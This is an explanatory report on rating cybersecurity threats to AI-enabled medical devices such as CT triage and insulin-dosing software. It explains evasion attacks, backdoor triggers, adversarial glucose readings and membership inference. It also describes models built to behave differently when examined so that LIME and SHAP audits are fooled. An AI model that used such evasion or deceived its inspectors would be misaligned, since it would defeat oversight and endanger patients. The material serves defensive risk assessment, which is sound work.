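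FIRST has since released CVSS version 4.0, which separates passive user interaction, such as an ordinary page visit, from active interaction. This distinction should settle some of the arguments about stored malicious code. For AI-specific attacks, where the official examples are less helpful, two people could rate each threat separately and then discuss the answers that differ. The record should include the individual answers as well as the total, so that later readers can see where the assessors used judgement.

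### Attacks that have actually happened

Some attacks on medical equipment are well documented. WannaCry disabled imaging machines in 2017. In 2016, the Hollywood Presbyterian Medical Center in Los Angeles paid a $17,000 ransom after criminals encrypted its files. Both attacks made computers unusable without relying on how an AI model works.

Researchers have shown that more specific attacks are possible. Mahler and colleagues cite researchers who made an implanted defibrillator deliver a shock that could cause a fatal heart rhythm. In an authorised test in 2019, Mirsky and colleagues, including two of the researchers behind TLDR, intercepted and altered CT scans on a working hospital's network. They also showed that software could add or remove signs of lung cancer well enough to mislead radiologists and an AI model. The hospital test supports a higher rating for access to the scans, but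 it doesn't show how often criminals attempt similar attacks.

Outside medicine, members of the public have manipulated deployed AI systems. In March 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of its release after users got it to post abusive messages, partly by exploiting its ability to learn from conversations. The incident is relevant to a device that learns from its users, but has little bearing on a locked CT model that accepts scans only from hospitals.

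A lack of reported attacks on a model is weak evidence that nobody has attacked it. Mahler and colleagues suggested in 2020 that reports of attacks on medical devices were rare partly because people had few incentives and no convenient way to report them. An altered scan is also hard to notice unless the hospital compares it with the scanner's original. Still, the ransomware cases suggest that criminals who want money have had simpler ways to get it than fooling a diagnostic model.

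### Attackers with AI tools

AI systems that can find and exploit software flaws may make some older ratings too low. How much a rating needs to change depends on what it measured.

In the vehicle method, such tools could reduce the time and expertise an attacker needs. If an AI system let a proficient programmer prepare the evasion attack in a month, the time points would fall from 17 to 4 and the expertise points from 6 to 3. The total would fall from 30 to 14, raising the rating from very low to medium. If the work took a week, the total would be 11 and the rating high.

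The CVSS exploitability score would still be 2.2, because none of its four metrics measures the skill or time an attack requires. CVSS has an optional metric for the maturity of available attack code, which a team could raise if a working tool appeared, but only 55% of the participants in Wunder and colleagues' survey used any of the optional scores at work. A team that relies on only the four basic metrics could therefore miss a change in the threat.

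Likelihood ratings that depend on physical access should remain more reliable, because an AI system can help someone write attack software but doesn't put that person in the same room as a sealed device. The need for network access is a less dependable barrier, because the same system might find a way into the hospital's computers.

FDA's expectation that exploitability will rise over a device's life applies whatever the cause. Manufacturers can use AI tools themselves to test for attacks before release. If a tool finds a working attack on the CT program, the team should assume that outsiders will be able to find it too. For devices already on the market, the first ratings to review are those set low because the attack was thought to need an expert or several months.

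## Where does explainability come in?

None of the rating methods described so far measures how explainable a threat is. The word appears in the published transcript of the Innolitics discussion, where Matt Hancock describes how a team chooses which threats to assess, but this is probably a transcription error. Explainability in its usual sense (how far people can account for a model's output) still affects a security assessment in a few places.

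### A word in a transcript

Hancock almost certainly said "exploitable" and "exploitability" where the Innolitics transcript has "explainable" and "explainability". In the transcript, he asks about a threat, "Is it explainable enough to, to warrant being included in the assessment?" He then asks whether the severity is high enough to need a control "in combination with the explainability".

The best evidence is the passage just before, where Hancock asked whether a threat was likely enough to include, then interrupted himself with a remark that the transcript gives as "you're not supposed to mess with these for likely and security". The remark makes no sense as printed, but it looks like a reminder that security assessments rate exploitability instead of likelihood. Todd (2024), an engineering director writing for the device trade press, quotes FDA's guidance to the same effect.

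Hancock also paired "explainability" with severity, as Giese's guide for the same firm pairs exploitability with severity in its risk matrix. The transcript has other similar errors, such as "packs" for PACS (a hospital's image archive), "model bios" for model bias and apparently "first testing" for fuzz testing. Ethan Ulrich had described real explainability tools earlier in the discussion but couldn't remember their names.

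Only the recording could settle the matter, but a team that took the printed word "explainable" literally could make a serious mistake. Engineers often can't say why a particular pattern of tiny pixel changes fools an image model, so a rule that kept only explainable threats might drop evasion attacks even after a tester had shown that they work.

### The path from attacker to harm

The printed word "explainability" does make sense in one way, because a team can't rate a threat until it can explain how the attack would lead to harm. Giese's example risk table has a "Sequence of Events" column for this explanation. In one entry, an attacker intercepts a scan inside the hospital and changes the patient's details. The device's software then matches the result to the wrong patient and sends the report to the archive. With the steps written out, the team can see where to intervene. Giese's controls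 for this entry are an encrypted connection, a list of permitted senders and a check on the scan's identity.

A path that stops too early can distort the assessment. Giese's entry for an AI model altered through the release process ends with wrong content in the report. He marks this as not leading to a safety risk and gives it a lower severity than the mix-up of patients. Yet in his threat table he writes that the same attack "silently alters diagnoses". If he had continued the path to the doctor who acts on the report, he would probably have marked it as a safety risk too.

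The team can write out the path without explaining the model's inner workings. For evasion against the CT program, it can write that an attacker intercepts and alters a scan, the program gives the scan a low score, and a patient with a bleed waits. A test can establish that the altered scan gets a low score even if nobody knows which parameters were responsible. If the team can't fill in a step, it should investigate or record the gap, because an incomplete path isn't evidence that the attack is harmless.

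### Noticing and tracing a wrong output

FDA's AI draft warns that users may not easily understand the logic behind an output, and that unclear information can make it hard to tell when a device isn't performing as expected. It also mentions devices that predict a patient's future health. The professionals who later see the outcome may not be the ones who used the device, so nobody compares the outcome with the prediction.

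Explainability affects security mainly by changing how long an attack lasts. Suppose an intruder causes the CT program to miss two extra bleeds a week across all its hospitals. If the manufacturer discovers this after three weeks, the attack has affected six patients. If it takes 20 weeks, the attack has affected 40. The attack is equally easy in both cases, and the harm to each patient is the same.

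An explanation could shorten that time, but only for some errors. If the program highlights the area that raised a scan's score, a radiologist who sees skull highlighted will suspect a false alarm. If the program misses a bleed, it highlights nothing and the scan stays in its usual place in the queue. When the radiologist finally reads the scan, the bleed is visible with or without an explanation.

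Explanations may be more useful to the manufacturer's engineers when they look for the cause of a fall in accuracy. The engineers could compare which parts of the image influenced the model before and after the fall. If the model has started responding to the image border, the cause may be a new scanner or altered conversion software. They would still need server logs and the scanner's original images to tell an accident from an attack.

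### Detection as a third factor

Safety engineers have long scored how hard a fault is to detect. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they list the ways each part of a product could fail and give each failure three scores from 1 to 10, for severity, for occurrence (how often it happens) and for detection. A high detection score means the failure is hard to detect. The product of the three is the risk priority number:

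risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

A security team could replace occurrence with exploitability. For two attacks on the CT program, it might get these scores:

| Attack | Severity | Exploitability | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware on the server | 8 | 6 | 1 | 48 |
| Gradual darkening of scans | 8 | 2 | 9 | 144 |

The detection score moves darkening to the top because darkening could go unnoticed for months. Without that score, ransomware would rank higher, 48 to 16.

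This ranking is fragile because the scores are ordinal, so they put things in order without measuring the distance between them. Nothing justifies treating darkening as exactly nine times as hard to detect as ransomware. Another team might use only two detection levels, 1 for obvious and 2 for hidden. It would agree with the first team about which attack is harder to detect, but its products would be 48 for ransomware and 32 for darkening, so ransomware would rank first again.

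Multiplying the scores also hides differences that matter. A deadly failure that people notice immediately (10 × 3 × 2) scores 60, the same as a minor one that nobody notices (2 × 3 × 10). For reasons like these, the American and German car industry bodies replaced the product of the scores with a table in their joint 2019 FMEA handbook. The table assigns high, medium or low priority to each combination of scores and puts the most weight on severity.

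FMEA also deals with parts that break, whereas an attacker may try to avoid detection. For example, an attacker who knows that the manufacturer tracks the average brightness of scans can keep each change too small to trigger an alarm. The team should therefore rate detection on the assumption that the attacker knows about the monitoring.

Even a sound detection score would measure many things besides explainability. The theft of a database can go unnoticed for months, however explainable the model is. The manufacturer would need access logs and alarms to detect it sooner.

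### How a saliency map works

Explanation methods can also serve as a control before release. In the Innolitics discussion, Ulrich imagined a training set in which X-rays of cancer patients had an X in one corner. A model might learn to look for the X. He said developers could discover this by checking which image features contribute to the prediction, but he thought they didn't do this often enough.

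A saliency map is a picture that shows how strongly each part of an image affects the model's output. One way to make it is occlusion. The software covers one region of the image, runs the model again and records how far the score falls:

importance of region R = f(x) − f(x with R covered)

Suppose the CT program gives a scan a score of 0.90. If covering the bleed lowers the score to 0.20 and covering a corner lowers it to 0.89, the program is relying on the bleed. If covering the bleed leaves the score at 0.88 but covering the corner lowers it to 0.15, the engineers should find out what is in the corner.

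*Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool* describes how researchers tried this procedure on a lung cancer model, using 20 images from 20 cases. The procedure takes a lot of computation, though it was manageable at that scale. On a 512 × 512 image, a 32-pixel square that moves eight pixels at a time has 61 positions in each direction, so a single map requires 3,721 runs of the model.

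Gradient methods are faster. They calculate how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly:

importance of pixel i = |∂f/∂xᵢ|

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) illustrates this with a model that has only two inputs, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The gradient is (w₁, w₂), so the explanation is the model's own parameters. For a real image model, the gradient differs from image to image, but software can compute it for every pixel at once. Someone preparing an evasion attack makes essentially the same calculation.

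### Shortcuts in COVID-19 models

Early in the pandemic, many researchers reported models that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, suspected that the models were recognising something other than disease. Developers had often taken X-rays of patients with COVID-19 from one collection and those of other patients from another. A model could then tell the two groups apart by any difference between the collections, such as the style of the labels. Janizek told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that such data allows a system to "just learn to recognize datasets instead of learning any true disease pathology".

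The researchers built a model typical of those in the published studies and varied it slightly. They audited hundreds of models on thousands of X-rays, according to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable for clinical use*. The models looked accurate at first, but their performance fell on data from elsewhere. Explanation methods helped to show why. *Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches* summarises the findings, saying that the models were using left and right markers, other annotations and the image borders.

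Nobody had planted these shortcuts, but an attacker could use them. If a model treats a certain marker as a sign of disease, adding or removing the marker may change the result, even without gradients or access to the training data. DeGrave and colleagues also warn that testing on outside data isn't enough, since a shortcut may work there too. This weakens the suggestion in the Innolitics discussion to get training and test data from different suppliers. If both suppliers mark their images in the same way, the test won't show that the model depends on the mark.

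Saliency maps can be hard to interpret even when they pick out something suspicious. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* examined saliency maps for correct COVID-19 predictions on X-rays from hospitals in Leeds. The maps consistently highlighted medically relevant areas, but the more detailed ones also picked out heart monitor wires, tubes and annotations. The paper describes these only as possible shortcuts. The model may have been responding to a tube or to the tissue around it. Engineers could test this by digitally removing the tube and running the model again.

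Maps also help little when the suspicious feature has no particular location. A mark in the corner stands out, but a faint noise pattern across the whole scan or an overall change in brightness does not.

### Maps that fail basic tests

A map can look convincing and still reveal almost nothing about the model. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) gives the example of edge detectors, which trace the outlines in an image. These outlines may look like a sensible explanation, but they are the same whatever the model has learned.

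Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests for this problem. The first replaces the trained model's parameters with random ones, either all at once or layer by layer. A model with random parameters has learned nothing, so its map should look very different from the trained model's map. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes the second test, which trains another model on the same images with shuffled labels. That model can't learn any real connection between image and label, so its map should also differ from the original model's.

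The researchers compared the maps in several ways, including the correlation between the pixels' ranks. Two popular methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, produced maps that barely depended on the model's parameters or training data. Such a map could keep highlighting the bleed in a CT scan after the model had stopped using it.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes part of this result. The researchers found that the outcome of the random-parameter test depends on the images and the task. They created images with two objects and trained each model to identify only one, so they knew which object the map should highlight. Guided backpropagation passed this version, so failing the original test does not prove that a method is useless everywhere. The researchers also note that nobody knows what the correct map looks like for ordinary images.

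Researchers still use the original test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* applied it to a new image model in 2025 and reported that the maps changed substantially when the model's parameters were randomized.

The manufacturer of the CT program could borrow the idea of setting a task with a known answer. Its engineers could train an experimental version on scans in which a corner mark alone determines the label, then check whether the map highlights the corner. If it does, the method can find that kind of mark in a model of this type, but they would still have to examine the model they intend to sell.

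They would also need to test the maps with radiologists if the product displays them. FDA's AI draft says that explainability tools can significantly mislead users unless developers design and validate them well for those users. A radiologist might trust a wrong score more because a neat coloured patch comes with it.

### Finding a backdoor

Backdoors are harder to find than shortcuts. A model uses a shortcut on ordinary images, so a map of an ordinary image may reveal it. If no test scan contains a backdoor's trigger, the maps may look normal.

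Engineers are more likely to find the trigger if they also make maps for the training scans, since the poisoned ones contain it. For a scan labelled "no bleed", they would look for a small area that raises the score when covered. But a large training set would need many maps, and a manufacturer that bought a finished model may not have the training scans.

Another approach is to search for the trigger directly, using software that looks for a small patch that lowers the score on almost every scan showing a bleed. If it finds one, the model may have a backdoor, but a universal evasion pattern can have the same effect on a clean model. Either way, the manufacturer has found an attack that works and needs to deal with it.

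### Attacks on and through explanations

Displaying explanations gives outsiders more information about the model. In the two-input model above, one explanation reveals both parameters. For a larger model of the same simple kind, an attacker who saw only the scores would need roughly one query per parameter. Real image models are harder to reconstruct, but their gradients still help an attacker. If the device returns the gradient for every pixel, with its sign, a black-box attacker no longer has to estimate it from queries. A rough outline of the important area reveals much less.

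Explanations can also expose training data. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2021) found that gradient-based explanations could reveal whether a record was in the training set, an attack called membership inference, because a model's gradients can differ between training records and new ones. Methods that alter the input and observe the result were more resistant. Explanations that show users the most influential training examples carry a more obvious risk. If the CT program displayed "similar past cases" from its training set, it would show one patient's scan to another patient's doctor.

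A dishonest developer can also build a model that misleads the people examining it. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* against two widely used explanation methods. Both methods feed the model many altered versions of an input, which often look unlike real data. The researchers built models that distinguished the altered versions from real records. These models based decisions on race for real records but used harmless features for the altered versions, and those features then appeared in the explanation.

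The experiment used tables of personal data, so it doesn't show that the trick works on CT scans. Occlusion has a similar weakness in principle, because real scans don't contain grey squares and a malicious supplier could train a model to behave well whenever one appears. A manufacturer that uses occlusion to vet a supplier's model could make this harder by filling the covered area with tissue from other scans and by not telling the supplier which method it uses. The deception requires control over the model, so someone who can only submit scans couldn't set it up.

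### Should explainability have its own score?

A separate score would help by forcing the team to ask whether anyone would notice a wrong output, which a rating of exploitability and severity can leave out. It would also fit FDA's advice to consider risks from information that users don't understand. Mondaq's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" On Clinical Decision Support Software And Wearable Products* reports that for software advising clinicians, the agency already focuses on whether they can understand the basis of the advice. However, that criterion helps determine whether FDA regulates the software as a device and isn't used to rate attacks.

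The arguments against a separate score are stronger. Explainability is mostly a property of the model, so every threat to the CT program would get much the same score, which can't help to rank them. The score would be irrelevant to threats such as stolen passwords. The team might also count the same problem twice, because an attack that goes unnoticed for longer harms more patients, and the severity rating may already reflect that.

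A separate score could also reward the wrong design. Adding detailed maps would improve the CT program's explainability but might make evasion and membership inference easier. If the maps failed the random-parameter test, the product would get a better score without becoming easier to understand.

FDA hasn't proposed such a score for newer devices either. According to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency suggests in its August discussion paper that risk be judged by a device's clinical significance and autonomy. FDA is accepting comments on the paper until 19 October 2026.

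A simpler solution is to add a note to each threat on who would notice the attack, how, and after roughly how long. For the gradual darkening of scans, the team might write that radiologists probably wouldn't notice, but that a monthly comparison with the test scans should reveal it within about two months. The team can then use that two-month figure to estimate how many patients the attack would affect.

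## How is severity judged?

An attack on a device first has a technical effect: the model gives a wrong output, the service stops, or someone sees data they shouldn't. A severity rating describes the harm that follows. To assign the rating, the team has to work out who relies on the device, what they would do after the attack and how soon.

### From technical effect to harm

Giese's firm begins with the list of assets and analyses what would happen if each one lost its confidentiality, integrity or availability. The same loss can cause quite different harm in two products, as a comparison of the CT program with a phone app that recommends insulin doses shows:

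| Technical effect | CT program | Insulin-dosing app |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong output | A patient with a bleed waits behind routine cases | The patient takes too much or too little insulin |
| Lost service | The worklist falls back to order of arrival | The patient works out the dose without the app |
| Exposed data | Strangers learn patients' diagnoses | Strangers learn when the patient eats and injects |

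Suppose an attacker makes each device wrong by a factor of two. In the CT program, the score for a scan with a bleed falls from 0.90 to 0.45, and the scan stays in its ordinary place in the queue. That can cost a life, but a radiologist may still reach the scan in time. In the insulin app, a normal blood glucose reading of 90 mg/dL becomes 180. A simple dosing formula would then give:

dose = (reading − target) / drop in glucose per unit of insulin

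With a target of 110 mg/dL and a drop of 50 per unit of insulin, the app recommends 1.4 units to a patient who needs none. If the patient takes them and doesn't eat, glucose could fall from 90 to 20. Anything below about 70 counts as low, and 20 is life-threatening.

In *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems*, Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2024) estimated the worst result of a wrong output for 20 devices on FDA's list of AI-enabled products. They called an error potentially fatal if the device is used for treatment or diagnosis in emergencies and an expert wouldn't have time to check its output. One example is the NuVasive Pulse System, which monitors a patient's nerves during spinal surgery. They labelled eight of the 20 devices "fatal", and for two others the worst result was loss of vision. Three of the 20 help people manage diabetes.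 Two of these, d-Nav and One Drop, were labelled "fatal" because their errors can lead directly to wrong treatment. For the third, WellDoc BlueStar, the worst result was a wrong diagnosis.

The researchers also marked two cancer tests as potentially fatal, although a pathologist normally has time to check a result. The label seems right, but it doesn't follow from their rule. A team that adopted the rule would need to extend it to cover harm that takes months to appear.

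Accident records are a better guide to severity than to likelihood, since a false glucose reading has the same effect on the body whether a software fault or an attacker caused it. Mitra and colleagues found over 1,460 adverse event reports for AI-enabled devices from 2015 to 2024. About 92% described malfunctions and 7.8% injuries. They also list a recall of 126,271 units of the Dario glucose app, which could log the same reading twice. The maker of an insulin app could use such reports to check whether its severity ratings are realistic. The worst case may still be more severe than the reports suggest, because an attacker can choose the moment when a wrong reading does most damage.

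### Harm to many patients at once

If a device can connect to a network or to another product, an attacker may be able to compromise many units at once. FDA therefore recommends a "multi-patient harm view", a set of diagrams and explanations showing how the device and the surrounding system would resist or respond to such an attack. Its example is a ward's bedside monitors all restarting together. The restart itself injures nobody, and if only one monitor restarted, nurses could watch that patient until it was working again. If every monitor on the network restarts, there may not be enough staff to watch everyone. FDA adds that these risks may require a different assessment from other risks, but it doesn't explain how to rate them.

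Giese contrasts the monitors with cloud-based radiology software that a radiologist operates. He thinks such software is unlikely to cause multi-patient harm, because it doesn't come into direct contact with patients or share a network with devices that do. A radiologist helps produce each output, and other clinicians read the report before anyone treats the patient. Giese argues that these people would introduce checks and delays even if an attacker could alter the reports.

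Giese's conclusion depends partly on his firm's narrow definition, which generally counts only incidents that harm several patients "simultaneously or in rapid succession". FDA's text refers to devices being compromised simultaneously and sets no limit on how quickly the harm must follow. An intruder who replaced the parameter file on the CT program's server would change the scores at every hospital on the same day, but patients would be harmed one at a time over several months. Giese's definition would exclude this incident even if it harmed more patients in total than the monitor example. A team that uses his definition should at least record the expected total separately.

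### Can a clinician catch the error?

Giese makes a general judgement that clinicians have a protective effect, and cites no measurements. That judgement is a reasonable starting point for software whose outputs a specialist checks without time pressure. But a clinician can only correct an error they notice, and Elnawawy and colleagues give two reasons why noticing may be hard. Patients with the same condition can have very different measurements, so a wrong value may look like normal variation. Many devices are also used for rare procedures or in emergencies, when the clinician has no earlier results from that patient for comparison.

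The clinician may also see the same false data as the model. If someone alters a scan before it reaches the hospital's archive, the radiologist reads the altered scan. Mirsky and colleagues' doctored lung scans misled radiologists as well as an AI model. In other products, the clinician may never look at the case. Mitra and colleagues list a 2024 report about a cardiac monitor whose AI algorithm dismissed an episode of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, as false. If nobody reviews dismissed episodes, a doctor elsewhere in the process can't correct the error.

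For the CT program, the radiologist's check is independent of the score but comes late. The team could therefore give a lower severity to "the bleed is never found" but not to "the bleed is found too late".

The reduction depends on how many errors clinicians catch. If an attack produces 200 wrong outputs and clinicians catch 90% of them, 20 reach patients. If they catch half, 100 do. A manufacturer that wants credit for human review should state the proportion it expects clinicians to catch and say where the figure comes from. Asking radiologists whether they trust the software wouldn't measure this proportion. The manufacturer could instead have them review a mix of correct and deliberately wrong outputs at their normal pace, without telling them which are which, and compare the results with their readings of similar scans without AI.

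Patients at home usually have less information for spotting a wrong output. Elnawawy and colleagues expect wrong outputs to be much harder to detect when no professional is present. A patient who sees a surprising insulin dose on a screen can at least measure again, but an automated pump may deliver the dose before the patient knows.

### Small losses of accuracy

An obvious failure prompts people to respond, whereas a small loss of accuracy can continue for as long as nobody notices it. The number of extra missed cases is roughly:

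extra misses = cases per day × rise in miss rate × days unnoticed

Suppose 100 hospitals use the CT program and each has 20 patients with bleeds a month, or 24,000 a year across all of them. The program normally misses 5% of these patients, or 1,200 a year. If an attacker raises the miss rate to 7%, the program misses 1,680 a year, so 480 more patients wait in the ordinary queue. At a single hospital, yearly misses would rise from 12 to about 17, which could easily be mistaken for chance.

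If the attacker instead shut down the server for two days, about 130 patients with bleeds would be scanned in that time, and about 125 of them would lose the priority the program would have given them. The outage would have to last nearly eight days to affect as many patients as the small loss of accuracy. Hospitals would also know about the outage and could phone the radiologist about urgent cases.

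These figures are invented, and the comparison changes with the assumptions. If the manufacturer noticed the loss of accuracy after two months, the loss would have affected 80 extra patients, fewer than the two-day outage. The calculation also treats every delayed patient alike. It doesn't apply to bedside monitors or a surgical device, where an obvious failure can kill someone within minutes.

The team also has to decide whether its severity rating measures only the worst harm to one person or also includes the number of patients affected. For any one patient, the small loss of accuracy is no worse than the outage, since both leave a scan in the ordinary queue. The two attacks would therefore get different ratings only if the rating included the number of patients.

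### An attack through a glucose monitor

Elnawawy and colleagues showed how a weakness in one company's accessory can lead to a dangerous output from another company's model. In their example, an app receives readings over Bluetooth from a continuous glucose monitor, a sensor worn on the body. A model predicts the patient's glucose level for the next 30 or 60 minutes, and the app uses the prediction to recommend insulin. They assumed that the server and the insulin pump were secure, and that the attacker could use known flaws to alter only the sensor's readings on the Bluetooth link. The attacker could also read meal and insulin records through the patient's phone but not change them.

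The researchers had in mind a commercial app, DreaMed Advisor Pro. Its maker keeps the model confidential, so they used a published prediction model as a stand-in, along with a public dataset from six people with type 1 diabetes. The dataset covers eight weeks at five-minute intervals, with about 10,000 training samples and 2,500 test samples per person. The researchers built one model for each person and another for all six together.

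The aim was to make the model predict high glucose when the real level was normal or low, so that the app would recommend insulin the patient didn't need. A program called URET searched for false readings that would have this effect. The researchers limited the readings to values that a patient with high glucose could really have: from 125 to 499 mg/dL for a fasting patient and from 180 to 499 after a meal. Without an attack, the models' typical error was about 18 mg/dL. Success rates varied widely between patients:

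| Real glucose level | Patient's state | Lowest success rate | Highest success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Fasting | 67.4% (patient 2) | 100% (patient 5) |
| Normal | After a meal | 44.2% (patient 2) | 97.9% (patient 5) |
| Low | Fasting | 72.4% (patient 3) | 100% (patient 5) |
| Low | After a meal | 28.0% (patient 3) | 100% (patient 5) |

The attack worked better on fasting patients because the false readings didn't have to be as far from the real ones. Elnawawy and colleagues suspect that some patients' richer records made their models harder to fool, but they didn't test this. If the differences hold more widely, an average success rate would hide the patients at greatest risk. Six people are too few to show how common patient 5's vulnerability is.

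In the experiment, an attack succeeded if the model predicted high glucose. The researchers didn't attack a real app, calculate insulin doses or involve any patients, so the harm is an inference from that prediction. The result also doesn't depend much on AI. The attacker replaced normal or low readings with high ones, which would have made the dosing formula above give a wrong dose too. The experiment is better evidence that the whole chain of devices needs protecting than that this type of model has a special weakness.

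Elnawawy and colleagues also argue that teams can underrate a flaw by assessing one device alone. If an attacker can read an insulin pump's commands but not change them, the risk looks like a minor loss of privacy. In the complete system, however, the attacker could use those commands to choose more convincing false glucose readings, and the researchers would then rate the risk as high. Reading the commands makes an overdose easier to cause but no more harmful, so a team that rates exploitability and severity separately would raise exploitability for the combined attack and base severity on the overdose.

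### What manufacturers publish about their assessments

The same researchers reviewed the documents published when FDA authorised AI-enabled devices to see how manufacturers had assessed security. For over 80% of manufacturers, they found either no information about their assessment or a method they considered inadequate. Another 5% used proprietary methods, which outsiders couldn't judge. The remaining 12% used established techniques, which the researchers also thought insufficient for connected AI systems.

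The 80% figure combines devices with no reported assessment and devices with poor assessment practices, which call for different conclusions. A public summary leaves out much of what a manufacturer gives FDA, so a missing assessment may exist in a confidential file. Elnawawy and colleagues overstate the evidence when they say that many manufacturers perform no security evaluation. They recorded no assessment guideline for 11 of the 20 devices they examined in detail. IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, is a more informative case. Its developers had considered several security risks to the software, but none to the compatible camera, which came with a Windows 7 computer. Malware on that computer could have altered the photographs before the model received them.

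Mitra and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, repeated the exercise with data up to April 2025 and got over 65%. They found that no summary before 2014 mentioned a security risk assessment, but that recent ones increasingly do. Part of the improvement may come from changes in what manufacturers choose to publish.

Elnawawy and colleagues also criticise the established techniques. STRIDE classes every false glucose reading as "tampering", whether the attacker altered it in the meter, over Bluetooth or on the phone. That is less of a problem if the team applies STRIDE to each component and connection separately. FMEA covers how one part might fail but not how that failure affects the model's prediction. CVSS, they say, gives a loss of availability the same rating in a glucose system as in a web application. This is fair for the base score, but a team can adjust it with CVSS's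 optional environmental metrics.

### Working back from harm with STPA-Sec

In System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec), engineers reverse the usual order by starting with the outcomes they can't accept and working back to the actions that could cause them. They treat the system as a set of controllers, including people, that give commands and receive information. In this view, an accident happens when the controllers fail to keep the system within safe limits, even if no part has broken.

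The method has five steps. The insulin column below builds on Mitra and colleagues' analysis of d-Nav, in which the hazard was low blood glucose and the dangerous action was injecting too much insulin.

| Step | CT program | Insulin-dosing system |
|---|---|---|
| Name the unacceptable loss | A patient dies or suffers brain damage because treatment came late | A patient dies or is injured |
| Name the hazard that could lead to it | A scan that shows a bleed waits unread | The patient's blood glucose falls too low |
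| List the control actions | The program moves a scan up the worklist | The app sets a dose and the pump delivers it |
| Say when each action is unsafe | The program doesn't move a scan with a bleed, or moves it too late | The dose is too high because the app received a false reading |
| Set limits that prevent this | No head scan waits longer than a fixed time, whatever its score | The pump doesn't exceed a fixed amount unless the patient confirms it with a second measurement |

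The main advantage for severity is that every attack leading to the same loss gets a consistent rating. An attacker might make the CT program leave a bleed in the ordinary queue by evasion, by poisoning or by changing the score after the model computes it. The patient waits in each case, and the limit on waiting time would help whatever the attack, even one that nobody had thought of.

STPA-Sec depends on a good list of losses. If the list includes only physical harm, the theft of patient data won't appear in the analysis. The method also doesn't estimate how easily an attacker could carry out the steps it identifies, so the team still needs an exploitability rating.

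### SAMD, a tool for finding the attack paths

Manufacturers can usually complete the first three steps from what they know about the device and its clinical use. For the last two, they also need to know about security flaws in every compatible accessory. *SAMD* (Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that helps with these two steps by looking for ways to feed false data to a model during use.

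The analyst gives SAMD a diagram of the system, a description of the device and the type of attack to which its model may be vulnerable. The tool then works in three stages:

1. It extracts the technologies named in the device's documents, such as Wi-Fi or an operating system, and discards any name that doesn't appear there word for word.
2. It retrieves up to ten of the most recent CVE records for each technology and asks a language model, GPT-4o, whether an attacker could use each flaw to insert or change data.
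3. It asks a language model to describe an attack through each relevant flaw in five steps, from reconnaissance to the effect on the patient.

The researchers tried SAMD on five FDA-cleared devices, including d-Nav and IDx-DR. It found all 30 technologies in the documents, then retrieved 165 CVE records and marked 57 as relevant. The researchers confirmed 36 of those 57 (63.2%). They also checked a random sample of 22 of the 108 rejected records for missed flaws and found none relevant. This is encouraging, but SAMD may have missed some. If 12 of the 108 had been relevant, a sample of 22 would have missed all of them about 5% of the time.

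Hallajiyan and colleagues report an average accuracy of 95.3% for the attack descriptions. Two other language models acted as judges, and a description counted as correct only if both accepted every step. The average gives each device equal weight, although the number of descriptions per device ranged from one to 17. If each description counts equally, accuracy is 32 of 36, or about 89%. All four failures were for IDx-DR, the device with 17 descriptions. The test used only the 36 flaws that people had confirmed, so it doesn't show how the tool would handle the 21 irrelevant ones it had let through.

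SAMD is much faster than an analyst. The researchers estimate that the work on IDx-DR would take a person five and a half hours and the tool about three minutes, although their own figures for the time per record imply nearly nine minutes for the tool. Some of the time saved would be spent checking the results, and the researchers recommend a final human review.

SAMD leaves out some flaws that the reviewer should pay particular attention to. It uses only the most recent records, and 35 of the 36 confirmed flaws dated from 2025, so it could miss an older flaw like the one in the retinal camera's Windows 7 computer. It also instructs GPT-4o to reject any flaw that only reveals data or only stops a service. That would exclude a fault that restarts every bedside monitor on a ward, and the read-only access to an insulin pump that Elnawawy and colleagues considered dangerous in combination with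 other flaws.

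## When does a threat warrant a control, and which control?

A threat warrants a control if its exploitability and severity together exceed what the manufacturer has decided to accept. FDA asks manufacturers to submit their acceptance criteria along with their scoring method. It advises them to consider the device's whole life when setting the criteria, because a weakness is harder to fix once the device is on the market. Giese publishes a full set of scales with an example system, so readers can follow a decision from the first rating to the last.

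### The example system and its scales

In Giese's example, a router in the hospital passes CT scans to the local node, a small program that also runs in the hospital. The node removes the patients' identities and sends the scans to an AI model on a cloud server. The server returns the results and keeps a copy of each anonymised scan in cloud storage, partly so that the company can improve its algorithm. The node then restores the patient's identity, writes a report and sends it to the hospital's image archive. Giese does not specify the model's purpose, so we assume here that it looks for bleeding, like the model in the CT program.

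He scores exploitability on two factors:

| Level | Proximity of access | Ease of exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (negligible) | Long-term or repeated physical access | Highly specialised conditions and tools, or several independent login factors |
| 2 (minor) | Temporary physical access | Some specialised equipment or conditions, or multifactor login |
| 3 (moderate) | A private network, such as a hospital's | Some specialised knowledge, or a single login factor |
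| 4 (high) | A local or short-range connection, such as Bluetooth | Few special tools, a widely known flaw or a weak password |
| 5 (very high) | The internet | No login and little specialised knowledge |

The exploitability rating is the mean of the two, rounded up:

exploitability = (proximity + ease) / 2, rounded up

Severity has four levels. A negligible attack has no bad effects, and a minor one causes temporary inconvenience. Moderate covers tampering with a single device or a small leak of confidential data. Serious covers the loss of essential clinical performance, a large leak or an attack that puts many devices out of service. The matrix then combines the two ratings:

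| Exploitability | Negligible severity | Minor severity | Moderate severity | Serious severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
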